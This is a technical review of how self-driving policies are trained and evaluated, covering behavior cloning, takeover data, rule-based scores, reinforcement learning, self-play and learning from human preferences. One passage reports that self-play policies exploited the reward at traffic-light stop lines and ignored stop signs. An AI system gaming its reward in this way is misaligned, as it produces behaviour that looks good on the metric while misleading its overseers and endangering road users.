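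The test may account for some of the difference. A drive failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The failure rate therefore partly measures how well the policy imitates, so it is less surprising that it fell along with prediction error. Each simulation also lasted only 30 seconds. At a highway speed of 30 metres per second, NVIDIA's cars would have left the road after about 33 seconds, just after a Waymo test would have ended. Waymo's result shows that larger cloned models trained on more data drive better over half a minute, but not how they do on a longer drive or how much of the gain came from data alone.

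#### A planner that can represent alternatives

The form of the planner may also limit what it can learn from more data. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a planner that must output a single path tends toward the average, which leads into the obstacle, and more recordings won't fix this. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Mercedes-Benz and a Max Planck institute compared single-path planners with diffusion planners, which can avoid this averaging. The diffusion planners gained more from extra data in closed-loop driving. They did best when they predicted the path and the speed separately instead of as one trajectory.

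Their final system completed 72.7 percent of the routes in Bench2Drive using imitation alone. The demonstrations came from a program driving in CARLA, the same simulator used for testing, so the policy never had to handle real camera images or inconsistent human driving. Training also shifted the virtual cameras at random to teach the policy to recover from its own errors.

Holtz and colleagues also improved the driving without adding any data. Their planner normally received a map of 100 by 100 cells. They hid the cells at the far left and right and merged the rest into a 25 by 15 grid. The success rate rose from 36 to 57 percent, while the prediction error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. With the full map, the planner had attended to distant and often irrelevant places, apparently because it had memorized landmarks. Compressing the map slightly further, to 20 by 12 cells, undid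 most of the gain.

Together, these studies suggest that the plateaus come from particular combinations of data, model and training rather than from an unavoidable limit of cloning. But none of them shows that a developer can get past a plateau just by collecting more ordinary driving data.

### Choosing recordings instead of adding them

A few well-chosen recordings can help more than many ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues picked two kinds of maneuver that their planner handled badly, both involving side roads. They increased the share of these maneuvers in the training set while keeping its size at 2 million demonstrations. Doubling the relevant examples reduced prediction error on these maneuvers by 10 to 17 percent, and quadrupling them reduced it by 23 to 33 percent. This took only hundreds or thousands of additional demonstrations. By comparison, doubling the whole dataset gives a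 12 percent improvement, according to the power law for that dataset. These were open-loop tests, so they don't show whether the car would also have driven the maneuvers better.

Someone still has to know which recordings to add. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, try to predict this from small trial runs. The team, mostly from NVIDIA, writes that the video collected for robots and vehicles can reach hundreds of millions of hours, which makes training on all of it inefficient. Their method has four steps:

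1. Divide the available clips into groups, for example by city.
2. Rank the clips in each group using the current policy's driving score on them.
3. Add small amounts from each group in trial runs, and fit a curve to the improvement: gain(n) = a · (1 − e^(−n/τ)). Here n is the number of clips added, a is the most that the group can contribute, and τ controls how quickly its benefit runs out.
4. Build the training set one clip at a time, always drawing from the group whose next clip promises the largest gain.

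Suppose that clips from Las Vegas could raise the score by at most 4 points, with τ = 1,000, and clips from Pittsburgh by at most 2, with τ = 200. The first Las Vegas clip adds about 4/1,000, or 0.004 points, and the first Pittsburgh clip about 2/200, or 0.01. The method therefore starts with Pittsburgh, although Las Vegas clips could eventually raise the score more. After about 183 Pittsburgh clips, another one would also add only 0.004 points, and the method begins to draw from both cities.

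In tests on NAVSIM data, Dimlioglu and colleagues matched the score from training on the full dataset while using 42 percent fewer clips. The score combined nine measures, including collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and comfort, so the method wasn't simply selecting for closeness to a human path. The method assumes that each group of clips helps independently of the others, which could be wrong if, say, a policy needs training on both city traffic and winding roads to handle a winding road with traffic. The savings may also be different for a fleet, since the full dataset had only 4,601 ten-second clips, less than 13 hours of driving.

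### What Tesla and Wayve say about their fleets

Tesla presents the size of its customer fleet as a major advantage. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, said in a conference talk in October 2025 that the fleet can provide hundreds of years' worth of driving every day. A century is about 877,000 hours, so by his figure one day's driving would far exceed the whole dataset in Waymo's study. But Elluswamy also said that most of this driving is uneventful and that Tesla collects data selectively, so his figure describes how much driving Tesla can choose from, not how much it trains on. In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe driving without supervision would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because rare situations are so varied. The curves in the scaling studies flatten gradually, and none of the studies identifies a mileage at which a car becomes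 safe.

Wayve, a British developer that supplies driving software to carmakers, emphasizes how little new data its system needs. In a 2025 post, the company said that several hundred hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, had brought a system developed in Britain to a comparable level in the United States. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that a few relevant examples can help a lot, but the company measured this itself and outsiders can't check it. Wayve has been more open about its research models. GAIA-1, a world model from 2023, learned from 4,700 hours of driving, and according to Baniodeh and colleagues, its generated video improved with more compute and larger models. Better video may improve simulated practice, but it doesn't measure how safely a car drives.

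## Takeovers, rewards and simulation after cloning

Since ordinary recordings teach little about recovery, developers refine a cloned policy in a second stage, post-training, using other signals. Yang and colleagues sort the methods into four families by the kind of signal:

| Family | Signal | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The action that a better driver would take | A planning program, a larger AI model, or a slowly updated copy of the policy |
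| Preference-based alignment | A preferred and a rejected behavior | Takeovers, safety rules, AI models, sometimes people |
| Reinforcement learning | A number that rates what the policy did | Driving rules, learned scoring models, predicted futures |
| Test-time refinement | A score for each of several candidate plans | A scoring model that runs in the car |

The first three change the policy's weights, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the cloned policy so that it doesn't lose what it has learned. Test-time refinement doesn't change the weights. It picks the best of the plans the policy generates, so it can't avoid the parked car if every plan hits it.

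One event can supply several kinds of signal. For example, a takeover shows an action to copy and also suggests that what the policy was doing was worse.

### What a takeover teaches

A takeover log, like DAgger's data, records a situation that the policy's own driving led to and how an expert got out of it. Ren and colleagues used 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each with 30 seconds of driving before and after the driver stepped in. Most of the problems involved navigation (36 percent), lane changes (34 percent) or avoiding obstacles (22 percent).

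A takeover is an ambiguous label because the log doesn't record the driver's reason. Some drivers step in when the plan was fine, and others are right to step in but do so only after the mistake has begun.

Suppose the policy is heading toward a street sweeper, and the driver takes over at second 20 and steers left. The training example at second 16 uses the recorded path for the next six seconds, which contains four seconds of the policy's faulty driving and then two seconds of the driver's swerve. A policy that copies this path learns to keep heading toward the sweeper for four seconds before swerving.

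Ren and colleagues therefore treat the recorded path as negative evidence at every moment in the six seconds before a takeover. Six seconds is also the length of the policy's plans, so these are the moments whose recorded path includes the takeover. The method works like this:

1. Collect alternatives. The deployed model supplies 32 plans, and software adds three randomly altered versions of each. It also makes five copies of the recorded path in which the driver's correction comes 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. With a two-second shift, the swerve around the sweeper begins at second 18.
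2. Train a scoring network to favor the alternative closest to the recorded path. Moments shortly before a takeover count only a tenth as much as others in this step.
3. For those same moments, also train the network to score the recorded path lower than the alternatives.
4. Replace the recorded path as the training target if the best alternative scores clearly higher. Outside the six-second window, keep the original target.
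5. Retrain the planning part of the policy on the revised targets.

The loss in step 3 is log(1 + e^(s − a)), where s is the score of the recorded path and a is a kind of average score for the alternatives. The loss is 1.31 when s is one point above a and 0.31 when s is one point below. This discourages the recorded path without treating any particular alternative as correct. A needless takeover still penalizes six seconds of good driving, but step 4 limits the harm. In a sample of training data, the method replaced only 34 percent of the targets in the window.

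Ren and colleagues tested the policies in simulations reconstructed from takeovers that they had kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of successful drives:

| Training | All 587 drives | Unprotected left turns | Another car cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model, no further training | 70.9 | 42.6 | 86.9 |
| Copying the recorded takeovers | 75.3 | 63.8 | 84.9 |
| Choosing new targets with fixed rules | 75.1 | 59.6 | 86.1 |
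| Full method | 81.6 | 72.3 | 92.7 |

Even simple copying helped overall, and the full method added about six points more. The gain depends heavily on details such as the number of shifted copies. With three instead of five, success fell to 75.9 percent, hardly better than copying. The surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. The researchers describe checks for collisions and invalid plans but not for missed turns, although navigation was the most common reason for a takeover. They did not report a road test of the retrained policy.

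### A program as the safety driver

Few academic groups have access to real takeovers. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used artificial ones produced in the CARLA simulator. A rule-based driving program runs alongside the policy and reads the exact positions of all road users from the simulator. It takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if the policy's steering differs too much from its own.

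The training uses each takeover twice. First the policy copies the program's action, as in DAgger. Then a variant of direct preference optimization treats the program's action as preferred and the policy's own most likely action as rejected. Liu and colleagues argue that copying alone makes good actions more likely but does too little to suppress bad ones. They tested this on Bench2Drive:

| Training | Routes completed successfully |
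|---|---|
| Cloning only | 25.4% |
| One round, copying only | 29.8% |
| One round, preferences only | 33.2% |
| One round, both | 34.9% |
| Four rounds, both | 40.8% |

The preference step seems to matter more than the copying step, but part of its advantage may come from extra training, because it used ten passes over its data and the copying step used only one. A fifth round brought no further improvement, although the teacher program completes 83.5 percent of the routes.

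The policy also had the inertia problem of earlier clones. The researchers added a fixed rule that presses the accelerator for one second whenever the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. This halved the share of the cloned policy's routes that ran out of time, from 29 to 14 percent, but left its success rate unchanged because the car broke more traffic rules. The policy can't tell a red light from a green one, so some of these violations were probably at red lights.

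A program's takeover labels are much cleaner than a customer's, because customers sometimes take over out of nervousness. When Ren and colleagues tried pairs of this kind with real takeovers, treating the recorded path as preferred, the policy succeeded in 76.3 percent of drives, compared with 77.2 percent without any preference signal and 81.4 percent with their own method. The pairs did not help, presumably because the recorded path before a human takeover is often a poor example.

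### Scoring a plan with rules

NAVSIM's rules combine five checks into one score. A simplified version looks like this, with weights chosen for illustration:

score = C × D × (5T + 5P + 2K) / 12

- C is 1 if the car hits nothing, and otherwise 0.
- D is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area, and otherwise 0.
- T is 1 if the car always keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and otherwise 0. Time to collision is how long it would take to hit another road user if both carried on as they were.
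- P is progress, as a share of what a safe plan could achieve.
- K is 1 if braking, acceleration and turning stay within comfortable limits, and otherwise 0.

Because C and D multiply everything else, no amount of progress can make up for a crash.

For example, a four-second plan to squeeze past a cyclist on a narrow road hits nothing and keeps the car on the road, so C and D are both 1. At one point the car is half a second from hitting the cyclist, so T is 0. It covers 36 metres where a safe plan could cover 40, so P is 0.9, and the ride is smooth, so K is 1. The score is (0 + 4.5 + 2) / 12 = 0.54. A plan that waits behind the cyclist covers 16 metres but keeps its distance, and scores (5 + 2 + 2) / 12 = 0.75. In this case, the plan that most people would prefer gets the higher score.

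They do less well when the hazard isn't on their list. In a post that appears in translation in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy describes a car that comes to a large puddle. It can drive through, or cross into the oncoming lane, which is normally dangerous but here is visibly empty. The simplified score would rate four possible plans as follows, with invented figures for progress:

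| Plan | C | D | T | P | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the puddle at full speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Go around it through the empty oncoming lane | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Slow down and roll through it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Go around it with two wheels on the verge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The score has no term for water, so the worst of the first three plans scores highest. A developer could add a rule against driving in the oncoming lane, and the later version of NAVSIM does check driving direction and lane keeping. But if that rule halved the score, the sensible detour would drop to 0.48, well below the score for rolling through the puddle. Another weakness is that swerving onto the verge would score 0 even if a truck were coming straight at the car. Hitting the truck would also score 0, so training on the score would not favor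 swerving.

Elluswamy's answer is to learn such trade-offs from human driving because they are hard to write as rules. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that in ordinary traffic, fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or a car yields at the right moment.

Ren and colleagues measured how much rule-based choices differ from human driving. For each of about 15,000 moments of expert driving, several methods chose from the same 133 candidate paths. NAVSIM-style rules picked the candidate closest to the human path only 0.32 percent of the time, compared with 0.86 percent for random choice and 12 percent for the learned scoring network. Average distance from the human path is a fairer measure of the rules, because many candidates probably pass every check. It was 3.8 metres for the rules' choices, 5.0 metres for random choices and 1.6 metres for the network's choices.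 The human path isn't the only good one, but the comparison suggests that rules can reject bad plans without identifying which acceptable plan a person would drive.

Many developers now train directly on the NAVSIM score, which makes it less useful as a test. Of the 21 post-trained systems whose scores Yang and colleagues list for the original benchmark, 19 fall between 88 and 92 out of 100. Only three of the 21 also have closed-loop results on Bench2Drive:

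| System | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40.5% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 30.6% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 57.7% |

Of the three systems, the one with the lowest NAVSIM score completed the most routes. Three systems are too few to overturn the strong correlation that Wang and colleagues found across eight, but a score may well predict driving performance less accurately once developers train on it.

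### Reinforcement learning from rewards

Group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning for driving, samples several plans from the policy for the same scene and compares each plan's reward with the group's average. The four puddle plans have an average reward of 0.69. Driving through at full speed is 0.31 above that, the detour 0.27 above, rolling through 0.10 above and the verge 0.69 below. Training would make the first three more likely, especially driving through at full speed.

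If all the plans get the same reward, training has no basis for favoring one over another. This often happens after cloning, because a cloned policy tends to produce similar plans, and in routine scenes nearly all of them are fine. Developers therefore look for difficult scenes and for ways to make the policy propose different maneuvers.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues at Waymo combined imitation with simple rewards, using more than 100,000 miles of city driving. They grouped their simulated test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding rewards helped most in the hardest scenarios, which the recordings covered least, and reduced failures there by over 38 percent.

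NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path. The company had 80,000 hours of recorded driving from 25 countries for training and testing. After imitation, the model trains on three rewards. For the first, a large language model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. For the second, a rule checks whether the planned path matches the explanation. The third penalizes collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path, so imitation remains part of the objective.

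NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time to its smallest model:

| Training | Explanation grade | Path matches explanation | Displacement error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Adds explanation reward | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Adds matching reward | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Adds safety reward | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When trained with only the explanation reward, the model wrote better explanations but followed them less often. Close encounters became clearly less frequent only after a reward penalized them.

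These figures come from planned paths on recorded scenes. NVIDIA also reports closed-loop results from a simulator built from driving logs. The model left the road in 11 percent of 75 difficult scenarios, compared with 17 percent for a version without explanations. But that comparison measures the benefit of training on explanations, not of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA also drove the model in a test car on city streets and reports that no human had to intervene, but it does not give the distance. The road test shows that the model can run in a car, but not how much the rewards improved its driving.

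### Practice on reconstructed and generated roads

Chitta (2026), in *World Modeling for Physical AI*, describes World Engine, a project he helped to develop. Software reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from driving logs, and a separate model adds rare events such as sudden cut-ins and near misses. A cloned policy then trains in these scenes by reinforcement learning. The resulting policy drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai, through construction zones, rain and poor lighting, without manual intervention.

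This is encouraging, but 200 kilometres is a short test. A car that needed help once every 67 kilometres on average would have about a 5 percent chance of finishing it without help. Chitta also doesn't report a comparable drive by the policy before reinforcement learning. He writes that imitation remains the main way to improve such a policy, which still depends on millions of hours of recorded driving.

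Tesla's simulator is a world model. According to Elluswamy's post, it learned from fleet data and generates images for all the car's cameras. Tesla can replay an old situation with a new version of its software, or make a nearby car cut in suddenly. In one demonstration, a person drove through generated video for more than six minutes.

Elluswamy presents the simulator mainly as an evaluation tool. He says it can also be used for large-scale reinforcement learning, but gives no results from such training. The post is therefore evidence that Tesla can train by trial and error in simulation, but not that it trained the software in its customers' cars that way.

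### Learning without human drivers

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to start from a cloned policy. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy without any human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the cars in a simulator, and every copy learns from the encounters. The reward was simple, and the policy had to learn through self-play how to merge or take turns at an intersection.

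The policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving per hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors, so the ten days of training amount to about 10,000 years. The policy beat earlier systems on three benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

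Both results come from simulation. The policy also received the positions of roads and vehicles directly, so it never had to recognize a pedestrian in a camera image. Still, the result shows that human demonstrations aren't necessary for learning robust driving in a simulator.

Later attempts suggest that the amount of practice only partly explains why Gigaflow worked. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps, then placed them among cars that follow a standard formula for keeping their distance. The policies collided at a different rate in this traffic than among copies of themselves, and more training didn't close the gap. The paper credits Gigaflow's better result to varying the rewards during training, which made some copies drive more aggressively than others and exposed the policy to many driving styles.

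*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to put a policy on the road. In simulation, their policies negotiated intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane, but they performed worse than Gigaflow on the benchmarks. They also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. That reliance works when every other car runs the same policy, but it is dangerous among people who may not give way.

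Some researchers therefore bring human driving back in, though in a smaller role. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play but adds a reward for behaving as a model of human driving would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses as little as half an hour of demonstrations. The table gives the share of simulated tests in which the policy caused a collision, with formula-driven cars as traffic:

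| Simulated maps used for practice | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |

Half an hour of human driving helped considerably, but three hours helped less, so the benefit doesn't always grow with more data. Practice on more maps had a larger effect. With 50,000 maps and no human data, the policy caused a collision in 3.8 percent of tests.

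Moving self-play to camera images is harder, because generating images is slow and the policy has to learn to see as well as to drive. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines self-play with a form of DAgger so that the policy needs less practice, then adapts the policy's vision from simulated to real images. The paper reports that the driving skills carry over to benchmarks made from real recordings, and proposes the method as an alternative to behavior cloning. The policy still practices with other road users only in the simulator, where every driver learned from the same reward.

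## How people judge driving trajectories, and what training on the judgments adds

A person looking at the four plans for getting past the puddle can immediately pick the detour as the best, although the simplified rule score ranked it second. Researchers collect such judgments mainly by asking people to choose between two trajectories or to rate each one on a scale. They have used the answers to fit reward functions, test planners and, in a few cases, train policies.

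### Fitting a reward to pairwise choices

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh and colleagues asked people to watch two short drives in a simple driving simulator and choose the better one. They assumed that people value a drive by a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars, and used the answers to estimate the weights.

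This requires a model of how people choose. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two trajectories, the usual choice model is

P(A is chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If two trajectories are equally good, the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A trajectory that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 percent chance. The model therefore allows for inconsistent answers, mostly when the two trajectories are about equally good.

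Suppose the reward has only two features, clearance from a cyclist and distance covered. One plan passes the cyclist with half a metre of clearance and covers 36 metres. The other stays 2.5 metres away and covers 16. If a person picks the second, they probably value two extra metres of clearance more than 20 metres of progress. The next question can offer a different trade-off, and each answer narrows the range of plausible weights.

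The method picks each question so that the answer will rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. Four features with ten possible weights each give 10,000 combinations, and an answer carries at most one bit of information, so even a perfectly consistent person would have to answer at least 14 questions. Real people need more, but the task can still fit into one sitting. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) later developed a version that prepares several questions at once, because people otherwise have to wait while the computer works out the next question.

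The reward can be fit from so few answers only because the list of features is short. If the engineers left out water on the road, no number of answers about puddles would make the reward penalize driving through them. A neural network can learn its own features, but it has far more weights to fit, so it needs many more comparisons.

To make simulated traffic more realistic, Cao and colleagues' TrafficRLHF (2023) fitted a reward to people's choices and then used it to train the traffic model by reinforcement learning. This improves the road users around a simulated car rather than the car's own policy. Tian and Goel note in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) that such earlier work learned its rewards from low-fidelity simulator data.

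Tian and Goel also timed five people as they ranked 500 pairs of traffic simulations by how realistic they looked. A pair took 0.7 seconds on average with one road user in the scene, 4.9 seconds with ten and 42.1 seconds with eighty. At these speeds, one person would need about 633 days to rank all the pairs the researchers used in training.

### How Waymo's raters score a path

WOD-E2E uses ratings instead of choices. Xu and colleagues describe the procedure for each segment:

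1. A rater watches the whole segment and picks the critical frame, the earliest moment when the event is visible and the car has just begun to respond. The rater also writes down the reason for this choice.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than twelve.
3. The rater picks three of these. One has to be appropriate, and the other two should show different and possibly worse behavior.
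4. Each path starts with ten points. The rater deducts two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. If a path has several faults at once, the rater can deduct more.

The raters see the camera images, the map and the positions of other road users. They can move back and forth in time to check each path against what those road users did next. This lets them judge situations where the usual rules fail, such as an encounter with a flock of birds, for which time to collision is hard to define.

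But the raters also judge with hindsight, and the other road users in the recording can't react to a path that the car didn't take. The choice of critical frame may also help the policy. By that frame, the car has already begun to brake or change lanes, so the recent motion in the policy's input can reveal part of the answer.

The deductions imply some odd trade-offs. A path whose only fault is passing dangerously close to a cyclist gets 8, the same score as a path that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so by this arithmetic a path with one safety fault still counts as safe. Raters may well be stricter in practice, but the published rule for extra deductions covers only paths with several faults.

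### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a policy's predicted trajectory with the three rated ones. It checks the predicted position at three and five seconds. Around each rated path at those times, there is a rectangle in which the prediction counts as a match:

| Time | Allowed error to the side | Allowed error ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
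| 5 s | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These limits apply from 11 metres per second upward. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half the size below 1.4 metres per second. Inside the rectangle, the prediction earns the full rating s of that path. Outside it, the score is

s × 0.1^(m − 1)

where m is the sideways error or the forward error, each divided by its limit, whichever is larger. The prediction gets the best score that any of the three paths gives it. RFS then averages the scores for the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

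Suppose the car is travelling at 12 metres per second and the best path has a rating of 10. After three seconds, the prediction is 1.2 metres to the side of that path, so m is 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. After five seconds, it is 1.5 metres to the side, which is within the limit, so the score is 10. If the other two paths are far away, the RFS is about 8.2. Being 20 centimetres over the limit at three seconds lowered the score at that time by almost four points, whereas being seven metres too far back at five seconds would not have lowered the five-second score.

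Unlike ADE, RFS can reward several different maneuvers in the same scene. Its weakness is that it gives the same score, 4, to a car that turns right when all three rated paths turn left, a car that takes a sensible route nobody rated, and a car that matches a path the raters gave only 2.

Xu and colleagues tested RFS by improving a model in ways that should help with rare events. Its RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.22 with training on WOD-E2E, to 7.30 with more cameras and to 7.39 when the model sampled several answers. The score moved in the expected direction, but this doesn't show that cars with a higher RFS drive better. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard, RFS and ADE were only loosely related. One model, WayNet, had one of the best displacement errors but a much lower RFS than most others.

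### Where people overrule the rules

Human drivers themselves lose points under NAVSIM's rules. On its test scenes, they fail the later version's lane-keeping check 13 percent of the time, usually for staying more than half a metre from the lane center for over two seconds. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, looked for scenes in which such a low score seemed unfair. They paired the path that the human drove with another path from a fixed collection, and built a test set of two types of pair:

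- In 663 pairs, one path kept to its lane and the other left it but made more progress.
- In 503 pairs, the paths differed only in progress, and the human had taken the slower one.

The annotator preferred the human path in 608 pairs of the first type (92 percent) and 304 of the second (60 percent). The annotator thus didn't always prefer what the driver did, especially when the driver was cautious. The annotator was the paper's main author, who labeled the whole test set and discarded pairs too ambiguous to judge. The researchers did not measure whether a second person would have agreed.

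They then trained a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text, to choose between the two paths. It sees camera images, a map with each path drawn on it, and the rule scores for lane keeping and progress. Most of its training labels didn't come from people. For pairs of the first type, the researchers simply assumed that the human path was better, and for the second they asked GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The last row of the table follows from the label counts and is not a result from the paper:

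| Method | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| NAVSIM's extended rule score | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 without special training | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the path that the human drove | 78.2% |

The rule score did worse than a coin toss because the researchers deliberately picked scenes where they expected it to fail. DriveCritic isn't told which path the driver took, so its result shows skill, but always choosing the driver's actual path would have matched the annotator's choice slightly more often. The comparisons add information beyond the driving record only in the 254 of 1,166 pairs where the annotator preferred a path the driver hadn't taken. DriveCritic also changed its choice in 18 percent of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths.

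In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked human annotators a simpler question, whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances, about 10,732 stretches of human driving that had scored badly under the rules. In these selected scenes, annotators usually judged the driving reasonable. Only 15.3 percent of the 33,577 two-second examples cut from the stretches carried the label "failure".

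The researchers used the labels to train a model that decides which of seven rules apply in a given scene, while ordinary software calculates the scores. Given a random reasonable example and a random failure, this system ranks the reasonable one higher 79 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when every rule always applies. The researchers left training a driving policy on its scores to future work.

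Sun and colleagues also tested their system on DriveCritic's pairs, after removing those they considered ambiguous, which cut the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862. The annotator must have preferred the human path in all 304 removed pairs, because that path won 912 pairs in the full set and 608 in the reduced one. The 608 comes from the score of a metric based on distance from the human path. Every pair contains that path, so the metric always chooses it, and it was right in 70.53 percent of the 862 pairs.

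There were also exactly 304 such pairs of the progress-only type. If these are the removed pairs, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair. Sun and colleagues describe a typical removed pair as a choice between creeping forward and standing still, where neither is clearly better. That may justify dropping a pair, but removing so many with the same answer makes the test easier for any method that favors progress, so DriveJudge's 83 percent agreement, against 76 percent for DriveCritic, is weaker evidence.

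### Training directly on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, trains a policy on pairs without first fitting a reward. It starts from a cloned policy and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. For a preferred trajectory w and a rejected trajectory l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β · log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] )

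π(w) is the probability that the policy in training gives to the preferred trajectory, and π_ref(w) is the probability from the frozen copy. The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same curve as in the choice model. DPO in effect treats β · log(π / π_ref) as the reward of a trajectory, so the loss is small when the policy's own probabilities explain the choice. The constant β controls how far the policy may move from the reference. With a small β, it has to move further to reduce the loss by the same amount.

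Take the cyclist again, with waiting as the preferred plan, squeezing past as the rejected one, and β = 1:

| Policy | Probability of waiting | Probability of squeezing past | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, before training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| One possible result | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Another possible result | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

In the second row, waiting has become 1.5 times as likely as before, and squeezing past has become half as likely. The ratio of these changes is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, so σ(log 3) is 0.75 and −log 0.75 is 0.29.

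The third row has the same loss, even though waiting is less likely than at the start, because the loss depends only on the ratio. Both plans lost probability to plans that nobody compared, which might be better or much worse. Developers can guard against this by combining DPO with imitation of a good path, which directly raises that path's probability.

### VL-DPO

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel et al., 2026) is the most direct published comparison of human and machine preferences for training a driving model. Five of the six researchers work at Waymo and the other at Carnegie Mellon University. They started from a model that Waymo had trained by imitation on a large internal dataset. The model predicts movements as tokens from the map, the traffic lights and the past paths of road users, without camera images.

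For each scene, the method creates preferences like this:

1. The pretrained model generates 12 possible trajectories for the car.
2. Software draws each one on an overhead map that shows the lanes and nearby road users.
3. The vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the 12 drawings together with five wide camera images from the last four seconds, the car's speed and the route command.
4. The model describes the scene, identifies the important objects, predicts what they will do, lists the risks and recommends a maneuver. It then picks the best of the 12 trajectories.
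5. The chosen trajectory becomes the preferred one in 11 pairs, one with each of the others. The training program averages the DPO loss over these pairs.

Gemini had no special training for this job, and the finished planner doesn't need it in the car.

The researchers tested several kinds of training on WOD-E2E. "Imitation" here means copying the path that human raters scored highest in each scene, and ADE measures the distance from that path over five seconds.

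| Training | RFS | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model only | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Pairs judged by Gemini, no imitation | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation plus pairs from human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation plus a maneuver suggested by Gemini as input | 8.06 | 2.72 m |
| Imitation plus pairs judged by Gemini | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The best RFS is 12 percent higher than the pretrained model's. The researchers also report a 10 percent reduction in displacement error, but they list the pretrained model's error as 3.20 metres in one table and 3.11 in another. Using the 3.11 figure, the reduction is under 8 percent.

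Imitation accounts for 0.55 of the 0.87-point gain in RFS, and Gemini's pairs for the other 0.32. Human judgment therefore helped most when it picked a single path to copy. Some of that benefit may come from practice on rare scenes. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not test a model that copied the recorded driving in the same segments. But in Waymo's earlier test of RFS, training on WOD-E2E added only 0.08 points to a different model, which suggests that practice does not explain all of the benefit.

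Training on Gemini's pairs without imitation raised RFS slightly but made displacement error about a fifth worse. This could be because probability moved to trajectories outside the pairs, as in the third row of the cyclist example, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

The two sets of pairs in the last comparison differ in more than the judge, so the result doesn't establish that an AI model is a better source of preferences than people. Human ratings of three paths yield only three pairs, while Gemini's comparisons yield 11. The paths that people rated also came from a separate prediction model, while Gemini compared trajectories generated by the policy itself, which is closer to on-policy data. A fair test would have people rank the same 12 trajectories that Gemini compared.

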